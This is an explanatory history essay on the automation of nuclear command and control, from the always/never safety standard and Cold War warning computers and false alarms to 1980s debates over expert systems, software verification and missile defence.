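# Nuclear automation from Cold War computers to machine learning: how the debate changed

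## The always/never standard and where it came from

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that warn a government of nuclear attack and carry its orders to nuclear forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, when the United States built the SAGE network to track incoming bombers, and people have argued over how far to trust them for nearly as long. Much of that argument concerns the always/never standard, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when someone with the proper authority orders their use and never detonate or launch otherwise. The standard began as a problem in bomb design, where engineers found a partial answer well before anyone had one for computers.

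The American system goes from a sensor reading to a launch in roughly these steps. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Computers filter the readings, calculate tracks and predict where the warheads will land. Officers on watch judge whether the attack is real, partly by checking that the satellites and radars agree, and bring senior commanders and then the president into a conference. The president chooses among prepared options. Staff turn the choice into a short coded message, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft check the codes before they act. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls this apparatus the "nervous system" of the American nuclear forces, with the president, who alone may order a launch, as its brain. Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed country also concentrates this authority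 in a single head of state.

Machines already do much of the detection and tracking at the start of this path, and much of the transmission and code-checking at the end. Software could also help in the middle by estimating how likely a warning is to be genuine or by drafting options for the president. A designer could technically connect the warning directly to the launch, but governments have chosen to put a person between them.

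### Why the two demands conflict

Every device that guards a warhead against accident or misuse is one more part that can fail and leave a dud when the order is real. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, makes this point in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The Army raised the same objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add switches to missile warheads that would close only when they sensed the conditions of a real flight.

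The two demands also differ over timing. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a safety engineer wants the arming circuit to stay open until the last practical moment, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way. Commanders want the lock off as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the force is ready. Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, gives the example of the B61-5 bombs on alert in Europe. The ageing F-4 fighters that carried them had no equipment to send the safety signal in flight, so the loading crew had to either send it on the ground or bypass the safety switch. The Air Force chose the bypass, which left the bombs on alert with one of their two safeguards against accidental detonation disabled.

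### Agnew's sentry and the coded lock

In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the weapons programme, toured storage sites in Europe with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory. At one airbase Agnew saw German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs. The German pilots had virtual control of the bombs, and a young American soldier stood guard. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) takes the story from Agnew's recollection many years later, so the details may be embellished. Stevens's history corroborates that Agnew made the trip and that the committee came home worried about custody.

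Earlier in 1960, two Sandia engineers had briefed Agnew on an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. It was meant for demolition charges, which are neither launched nor dropped and so give a sensor nothing distinctive to detect. The pulses provided an artificial signal instead. Agnew saw that if a higher headquarters kept the code, the same switch would stop whoever held a weapon from using it without authorization. Sandia first called the device the "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive", and it became the permissive action link, or PAL.

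In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American and allied. In the attached advice, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, distinguished several possible aims for the locks, in increasing order of difficulty: stopping a single deranged individual, satisfying the legal requirement of American control, restraining American or allied troops in a crisis, and defeating an organised group that had seized a weapon. Wiesner thought the available hardware was "probably decisive" against the lone individual and would deter troops from acting without orders, but was not enough against a group with time to work on the bomb.

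On the "always" side, Wiesner judged the device simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable. But the weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from headquarters, so the concern shifted from hardware to communications. Wiesner's fallback was to release the number to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded it. That would make the weapon as ready as before, but it would also bring back the risk of unauthorized use, quite possibly during the crisis in which Wiesner hoped the lock would restrain the troops.

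### Three accidents and a letter

Permissive action links (PALs) guard against unauthorized use. Preventing accidents required other safeguards, which became more urgent when bomb designs changed. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, which crews inserted shortly before use. From the late 1950s, factories sealed the nuclear material inside the bombs, so safety came to depend on switches.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Weaver quotes a later memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, who pointed out that short circuits and human error had put the same kind of switch in the wrong position on other flights.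 In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered radioactive material. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The day after the crash, the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert.

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) presents the numerical safety limits of 1968 as a reaction to these accidents. But according to Stevens, the discussion began in 1967, before Thule, and its immediate cause was a badly worded requirement. A typical specification of the time capped the probability of a premature detonation at one in a million without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year, or for the whole stockpile.

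Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, calculated that if each of about 10,000 weapons carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the stockpile would be one in a hundred. No official could defend that risk. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident, so Walske separated accidents from normal conditions, for which he asked for a much lower risk. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance across the stockpile would be one in 100,000.

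Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set both limits, at one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. The usual summary gives these figures correctly but omits that they apply only to detonations caused by malfunction of the weapon's own components, when no signals reach it except specified ones such as those for monitoring. They do not cover a person sending a correct arming signal by mistake or out of malice. Both limits also apply only before launch or, for bombs, before the first arming signal. For a missile warhead between launch and its final arming signal, Walske allowed one in 10,000.

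### How to support a number that small

Nobody can establish such figures by testing alone. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure. For a rate below one in a billion, it would need about three billion. Wolfgang, reasoning less formally, speaks of tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, and even that is more than the laboratories would ever build.

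The accident record is even weaker evidence. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation. Treating them as identical trials gives an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. But they were not identical, since several involved bombs with no core.

Stevens had seen the opposite problem in contractors who trusted calculation too much. Their fault trees, diagrams of every way a system might fail, gave final probabilities as low as 10⁻¹¹ with no data that could support them. To see how hard a sound calculation would be, Stevens's department ran its best program on the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove, chosen because it was unclassified and had about as many switching functions as an early bomb. Even the stove had too many possible failure paths to examine.

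So the department changed the question. Its engineers stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire and asked whether they could make it behave in a way they had predicted beforehand. By mid-1969 they had an answer that needed only a few simple devices:

- A metal barrier encloses the parts essential to detonation and keeps stray electricity out.
- The arming signal passes through the barrier only by way of "strong links", tough switches that close on a complex pattern of pulses unlikely to arise by chance. In later versions a wrong pattern locks the switch for good.
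- Inside the barrier sits a "weak link", a part the weapon cannot fire without, which heat destroys well before the barrier or the strong links give way.

Wolfgang compares the last arrangement to a race to see whether a steel padlock or an ice-cream bar melts first. The designer only needs to know that the parts will fail in the same order, however hot the fire is and however long it burns.

If each of two strong links fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million. Showing that a link meets the one-in-a-thousand limit takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a small component.

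The argument works only if the two links fail independently. If a common cause such as a crushing impact defeats both links in one accident out of 100,000, the weapon misses Walske's limit by a factor of ten, however well each link did in separate tests. The case for independence has to come from the design's few parts, different mechanisms and known melting points. Weaver concedes that true independence becomes harder to achieve as complexity grows, which would make the method harder to apply to a large computer program.

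The new safety design was adopted slowly, even though the engineering was sound. Walske had expected the new limits to add nothing to development time or cost. In 1974 two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, showed officials circuit boards burned in weapons incidents to persuade them that bombs already in service were unsafe. Burr reports that Donald Cotter, by then a senior Pentagon official, answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Cotter was one of the two engineers who had briefed Agnew on the coded switch in 1960. As late as 1990, according to Weaver, only half the stockpile had the new safety design.

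### From the warhead to the chain of command

The political scientist Peter Feaver extended the standard from the weapon to the organisation that controls it, under the name "always/never dilemma". Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, restate it and add a third demand, for unusually strict civilian control. Applied to the organisation, "always" means that an order must get through even after a surprise attack has killed the president or cut communication lines, and "never" means that no crew may act on an unauthorised order.

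Feaver and Geers's main example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if contact is lost. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior American commanders held this authority. Pre-delegation would not have worked if the PAL codes had stayed in Washington, so these commanders had to have everything a valid order required. Any of them could therefore have made an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below them. Arceneaux applies the dilemma to other nuclear states and argues that those that delegate early in a crisis make escalation more likely.

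Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage of *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in which Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, takes up Feaver's phrase. Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible" by requiring it to be ready at every moment to destroy a vast range of targets and never to have a serious accident. He concluded that the commands had performed worse than the public knew, though better than anyone should have expected.

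In 2010 Sandia made a documentary about its own safety work called *Always/Never*. Burr, who published the film after its release under the Freedom of Information Act, admires it but notes that it passes over launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles before any enemy warhead has landed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman long-range missile, appears only briefly and told Burr that most of his interview had been cut. Blair objected to the idea of balance itself. He argued that for the most destructive part of the arsenal, practice leaned "much more strongly toward always". Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977, fifteen years after Kennedy's order for Europe. Blair said that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

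That last claim depends on Blair's account, but declassified papers confirm the pre-delegation he also complained of, and the late date for the Minuteman codes suggests that "always" and "never" were not given equal weight. Sagan's more favorable judgment is compatible with Blair's because Sagan was assessing outcomes, while Blair was describing which risk planners had chosen to accept. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the priorities should now be different and warns against reviving dangerous features that planners once thought necessary.

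No numerical limit comparable to Walske's appears to be public for how often warning software may report an attack that is not happening. Walske's own limits do not cover this risk, because a bomb that met them in full would still explode if a false alarm led a president to send a correctly coded order. Weaver suggests that command systems could borrow more fail-safe features from warheads without blocking legitimate orders. But a bomb has a safe way to fail that a warning computer lacks. Nobody needs the bomb to work after a crash, so the designer can let it destroy its own firing circuit. A warning computer has to work during an attack, when conditions are at their worst, so shutting itself down then would fail the "always" requirement even if it satisfied "never".

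## Computerized warning and launch on warning

The United States first added computers to its warning system to deal with bombers, which would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut that time to minutes, and critics began to ask whether anyone would have time to check a computer's output before acting on it.

### SAGE

In 1953 the Air Force hired the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set up an experimental air-defence network on Cape Cod. Its engineers converted radar sightings into digital form and sent them over special lines to a computer, from which a commander could call up a current picture of the air battle. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, describes how the experiment grew into the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE.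 Each SAGE direction centre held two large computers, one working and one on standby. The computers took in reports from many radars and helped operators track aircraft, identify them and guide interceptors to hostile ones.

People still decided whether to use force. Under the policy of the mid-1950s, officers had to identify intruders as enemy aircraft before using air-defence weapons. Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers, which would carry out any retaliation, would fly to their launching points and wait for an order that only the president could release.

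Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, disputes the usual account of SAGE, in which planners saw a danger from Soviet bombers and rationally chose digital computers to meet it. His title refers to a model from organisational sociology in which problems and solutions in a large bureaucracy can arise separately and then join unpredictably. Volmar argues that the Air Force made a series of choices in this way. Each looked reasonable to the organisation that would use the system, but together they did not provide a defence against thermonuclear war. They did let the government show that it was acting, and they turned awkward political questions about command into technical projects.

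The record gives this argument a good deal of support. The Air Force planned 46 SAGE installations and built 22. When the one at North Bay, Ontario, opened in 1963, five others had already closed because the Soviet Union had invested in missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The Army refused to let SAGE direct its anti-aircraft guns and missiles. In 1956 the defense secretary gave SAGE control of the weapons but let the Army keep its own system to relay the commands, a settlement that Wainstein and colleagues call "something for everybody". They still trace SAGE's origin directly to the Soviet bomber threat. That threat explains why the government wanted better air defence in 1953, but not why construction continued after 1957, when Soviet rockets had made the centres easy to target and largely irrelevant.

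### Thirty minutes or less

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the Air Force built in Greenland, Alaska and Britain from the late 1950s, could detect it about halfway through its flight. In the early 1970s infrared satellites increased the warning time to 25 minutes or more. Submarine-launched missiles undid part of this gain because their flights were shorter. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on defence, put the flight from a submarine to the American missile fields at ten or fifteen minutes.

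After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater described the warning chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). It began with satellites, whose readings the system compared with recorded infrared signatures of Soviet missiles. Data from the satellites and from the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles went directly to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. All other radars reported only to NORAD. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts, where duty officers could compare them with some of the direct readings.

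If anything looked odd, the duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president, which nobody had ever called.

From January 1979 to June 1980, the officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly one every four days. Only four alarms went as far as a threat assessment. Other heat sources on the ground and in the atmosphere can resemble a rocket, and Hart and Goldwater called setting the sensors "a continuing problem". A less sensitive detector would have produced fewer conferences but might have missed a launch, so the always/never standard already applied to the choice of a threshold.

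The time left for a decision depended on how quickly the missiles could be launched. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified records, found a McDonnell Douglas study from the 1970s that allowed 15 minutes for sending the order and launching the Minuteman force. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, says the crews needed three minutes at most. Against a missile from the Soviet Union, the study's figure leaves 15 minutes for detection, assessment and the president's choice, while Blair's leaves nearly 27. Against a submarine missile ten minutes away, Blair's figure leaves seven minutes and the study's leaves none.

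### Four false alarms

The Greenland radar, at Thule, began limited operation on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the rising moon. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, reports that the system indicated a massive missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. Borning, a computer scientist, blames the specification, whose writers had not considered the moon. Wainstein and colleagues give a less alarming account in the official history, noting that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later added filtering to remove such echoes. If Borning's figure is right, it can only have measured how well the echoes matched the possibilities the designers had considered.

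On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Documents later released by the National Security Archive put the number of missiles at 1,400. The missiles were part of a simulation. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Missile bases went on a low-level alert, which according to Schaefer (1981), *'Launch On Warning'*, involved taking the launch keys and verification codes out of their strong boxes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning centre checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. The alert lasted about six minutes.

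Borning and the Union of Concerned Scientists both attribute the alarm to human error with a test tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was running a test with software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Whatever the operator did, the error was possible because tests and real warnings shared the same computers. NORAD opened a physically separate test centre in September 1980.

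The Archive also connects this alarm with a story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the alarm nearly reached the president without a missile attack conference.

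The third failure began with a chip that cost 46 cents. It sat in a small NORAD computer that put warning data into messages for the other command posts. To keep checking the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, twos began to replace some of the zeros at random. The messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting errors, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Defense Secretary Harold Brown set out the events of 3 June 1980 for Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

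- At the start, SAC's screen showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200.
- Within two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Borning puts the number at about 100 B-52 crews.
- After six minutes SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by BMEWS.
- After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.
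- After 32 minutes the threat assessment conference ended, and SAC called off its alert a minute later.

Borning writes that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but Brown's memorandum, written within days of the event, is the better source for its length. Hart and Goldwater help to explain the difference between the two accounts, since they found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. Standing down took much longer. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had started the post's launch procedure.

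NORAD kept the same equipment running to find the fault, and on 6 June the false data came back. SAC's crews started their engines again. A program NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not identify it in time. Later that month the Joint Chiefs ordered commands to confirm such warnings and restricted how forces could be moved in response to computer-generated threat data, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive.

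Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the machine's mistake. But they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived amid stray data. Brown similarly told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Scott Sagan thinks officials took too much comfort from the outcome. In his view, a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have made the duty officers less sceptical. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the organisation avoid examining its own design.

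Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways, but one had, less than four years before his article. In September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were tense, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, writes that Petrov was unsure of the warning, delayed reporting it, and then told his superiors that he believed it was a computer error. No attack was under way. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had ended in calls between several command posts, but in Klare's account the outcome of the Soviet alarm depended on what a single officer chose to report.

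### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles must both confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect hot exhaust and radars track objects on ballistic paths, so something that causes a false alarm in one will seldom cause one in the other.

An invented example shows how much the rule can achieve. Suppose that each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the two err independently. The chance that both do so on the same day is

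1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which means once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Now suppose that some shared cause fools both sensors on one day in 10,000. The combined chance is then roughly

1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/9,900

or about once in 27 years. The shared cause is ten times rarer than either sensor's own errors, yet it accounts for 99% of the double alarms. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the figure would stay at about 27 years.

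The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". That is fair if errors come only from the sensors, but the faults of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers that handled or passed on the sensors' results. On 3 June 1980, a single chip produced reports of submarine missiles and then others labelled as coming from BMEWS, so an officer who saw only NORAD's messages might have believed that separate sensors had found separate attacks. The officers avoided this mistake because they could also look at the sensor readings directly.

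Confirming an attack also takes time, because satellites detect a launch almost at once but the BMEWS radars detect an intercontinental missile only halfway through its flight. Waiting for both makes it less likely that a country will launch its own missiles by mistake, but leaves it less time to launch them if the attack is real.

### The case for launching on warning, and against it

Launch on warning appealed to planners because missile silos cannot move and Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. Borning cites an older Soviet missile with a typical miss distance of 1,400 metres and a newer one with 350 metres. The Congressional Research Service (1981) considered the vulnerability of land-based missiles the most controversial strategic weapons question before Congress. Launch on warning was one of nine proposals it reviewed, along with moving missiles among many shelters, defending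 them with interceptors, and relying on bombers and submarines alone.

Launch on warning had the advantage of needing no new shelters or missiles. If the Minuteman missiles launched in time, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos, and a Soviet planner who expected this would have little reason to attack. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970 and later, as defense secretary, backed including a version of the option in the nuclear war plan.

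Opponents argued that the warning sensors were unreliable. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of long-range radar were false, and that the coming satellites might produce one false alarm a year. Even that would be far too many if a single satellite report could trigger a launch. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, thought the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the country into it. Odom, the assistant in Brzezinski's story, added in 1979 that many of the American missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty. Others rejected the premise that the Soviet Union would strike first. Schaefer quotes the arms negotiator Paul Warnke, who saw no sense in a Soviet strike that would leave American submarines and bombers able to retaliate.

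The two camps did not always mean the same thing by launch on warning. Schaefer describes it as leaving the decision entirely to machines, with at most a yes or no from the president. Officials generally assumed that the president would decide. Herbert York, a former weapons laboratory director, thought the difference was smaller than it looked, because anyone deciding at such short notice would be a "preprogrammed President".

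Garwin offered the most careful design for launch on warning, to be used only if American submarines became vulnerable. On satellite evidence of a massive attack, about 50 Minutemen would take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. The response would be fixed beforehand, so national leaders would only have to judge whether the attack was real. A mistaken launch would waste some missiles but need not destroy a city.

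Garwin estimated the risk of accidental launch by calculating how often a random signal would match the 20-digit code. Each signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching. At a thousand random signals a minute, or about 5 × 10⁸ a year, a match would occur about once in 200 billion years. He expressed the result as a loss of less than a tenth of a second from the average human life.

Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading because it left out nearly everything else that could go wrong. It covered random noise that happened to imitate an order, but not leaders who sent the correct code because they believed a false warning. If that mistake happened only once in 10,000 years, it would still be about 20 million times as likely as Garwin's accident. The proposal also made the mistake easier to make by giving up the second kind of sensor and relying on infrared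 satellites alone. And the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming without knowing that they were unarmed. According to Schaefer, Garwin did admit that some chance of error would remain, but judged the deterrent worth the risk. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether the probability of one kind of failure was a useful guide to the overall risk, and less about whether the system could fail.

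President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about its response. Blair told Congress that in practice American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", because commanders doubted that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He thought the warning system was fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify relying on launch on warning. Blair was a critic of the policy, but he recalled practising such launches a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

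In *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, a suit in the federal district court in San Francisco, the plaintiff argued that the defense secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He claimed that this took away Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully handed the president's powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to decide. The suit was still pending when Borning wrote about it in 1987.

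### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced the same problem more acutely because it kept more of its weapons in silos and American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. Its defence minister denied in March 1983 that it was adopting launch on warning, but Blair later concluded that the policy became central to Soviet planning as the warning systems improved.

The Soviet Union also developed a system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could give a launch order. Published accounts broadly agree that if the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit the launch order to missiles in their silos. Perimeter was semi-automatic, because the officers had to act before the missiles would launch. In principle, it also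 reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because the Soviet Union could retaliate even if its leaders died before acting.

Much else about Perimeter remains uncertain, including how much discretion the officers had. Blair was uneasy that it combined so much automation with so few people. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system might have been operating as late as the early 1990s, and that no one could trace its development until Russia opened its files. Klare cites Russian media accounts that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of artificial intelligence, but press reports are weak evidence for how such a secret system works.

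## The 1980s dispute over whether software could be trusted

In 1983 two American programmes widened the argument from the faults of particular warning computers to the limits of software in general. In March President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a proposal that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In October the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, issued a plan for computers that could cope with the unexpected.

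### Rules for an unpredictable battlefield

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, argued that computers with "inflexible logic" were losing their value because military situations were becoming harder to predict. Its example was a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, the other side had sent aircraft in groups of four, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them. The remedy was logically simple, but the troops had no way to enter it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and send it out by air, which took several days even as a crash effort.

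DARPA proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on machines that could adapt. Besides faster chips and programs for vision and speech, it planned three initial applications: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help aircrew handle information, and a battle-management system for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. None of them would launch nuclear weapons. But DARPA also mentioned defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case. It said systems would have to react so fast that people would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automation, even though the factors affecting those decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

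DARPA placed its greatest hopes in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and treated systems that learn from experience as a future extension. An invented expert system for missile warning might have three rules:

1. If a satellite detects a rising plume of hot gas, report a possible launch.
2. If there is a possible launch and a radar detects a missile on a matching path, report a probable attack.
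3. If there is a possible launch and the radar detects nothing, report a probable false alarm.

Suppose the satellite detects a plume and the radar detects nothing. The first rule applies, so the program adds "possible launch" to its list of facts. The third rule now applies too, and the program reports a probable false alarm. It can also display the two rules it used. DARPA contrasted this ability to explain a conclusion with the "black boxes" of older software. If the conclusion is wrong, a specialist can change one rule and leave the rest alone. DARPA expected this to make problems like the radar's easier to fix.

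In the same example, if the radar has lost power, it detects nothing, and the program dismisses a real attack. A fourth rule could make the program check the radar first, but somebody has to think of it. Borning made this objection to DARPA's battle-management system, which he expected to give useful responses only in situations that the experts behind its rules had anticipated. Rules that are easy to edit might have saved the radar crews several days, but during a missile attack nobody would have time to notice the mistake and correct the rules.

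### What a proof of correctness proves

Some computer scientists hoped to get rid of programming errors by mathematical proof. In formal verification, a person or a computer proves that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do in each circumstance. Such a proof can cover every case the specification describes, including those that nobody has tested.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, used a small example to show what such a proof leaves out. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and writes this specification:

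Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

A program might be specified to return two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and a proof that the program is correct would be valid, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, the program could still return −1 and −14, and a proof that it meets the new specification would also be valid.

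Smith concluded that a proof of correctness establishes only "relative consistency" between the program and its specification. Designers base both on a simplified model of the world, and the proof does not show whether that model is accurate. A proof would therefore not have prevented the moonrise alarm of 1960. Borning made the same argument and considered specification the hardest problem in building software for command and control.

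The argument is sound, but proofs are still useful. Smith himself valued them because designers who try to write one have to spell out their assumptions and often find bugs along the way. He objected to the word "correctness" because it implied more than a proof could establish.

Critics also objected that the software would be too large to verify. In 1985 computer scientists could verify programs of several hundred lines at most, while official estimates for SDI ran to ten million. This objection is much weaker now. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code, and engineers have since verified compilers and cryptographic software. But the seL4 proof shows only that the code meets its specification, assuming the hardware also behaves as described. People still have to write the specification, so a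 modern warning program could be proved correct against one that omits radar echoes from the moon.

### Testing for a crisis

Experience can reveal what a specification has missed. Smith observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked well enough in its real setting for some time, and they expect it to fail occasionally. Borning argued that nuclear command systems could never gain this experience in the conditions that mattered most, when both superpowers were on high alert. Routine operation would soon expose a problem like the moonrise, but nobody could responsibly stage a series of high alerts to look for bugs.

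The first space shuttle launch, delayed at the last minute by a software fault, shows how easily such faults can survive until real use. The shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. According to Borning, a correction to an earlier timing problem had left a one in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise properly when switched on. By the same arithmetic as for the warhead switches, the engineers would have needed about 200 starts to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. They could run that many tests with a spacecraft on the ground, but nobody can repeat a nuclear crisis 200 times to test software.

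Engineers could instead test the parts separately and simulate the rest. Smith replied that a simulation also depends on a model, so it can show how a program behaves in the model but not whether the model matches the world. Smith slightly overstated the problem, because a second team with different assumptions might include something the first left out. Recordings from real sensors can also contain events neither team imagined, although no such recordings exist for nuclear war.

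Borning argued that nobody had good grounds for confidence in the systems, but he did not claim to prove that they would fail. Even if nobody can be sure that an untested system meets the "always" half of the always/never standard, it may still deter an attack, because the enemy cannot count on its failing. Doubt about the "never" half, whether the system might start a war by mistake, has no such benefit.

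### Parnas and missile defence

The problem of testing was most extreme for SDI. To destroy missiles while their engines were still burning, the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of launch, leaving national leaders almost no time to make decisions. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained in eight short essays why he had resigned that June from the panel advising SDI's managers on battle-management computing. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had not previously objected to defence research. He presented his objections as purely technical.

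Parnas began with the difference between software and most other engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or the signal normally produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can infer a lot from a few measurements. In a program, one changed condition can make the computer follow an entirely different path. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations, which a tester running a million a second could try in 13 days. With 60 conditions, the same tester would need more than 36,000 years. Programmers can check the software in small parts, but he warned that the parts still interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind.

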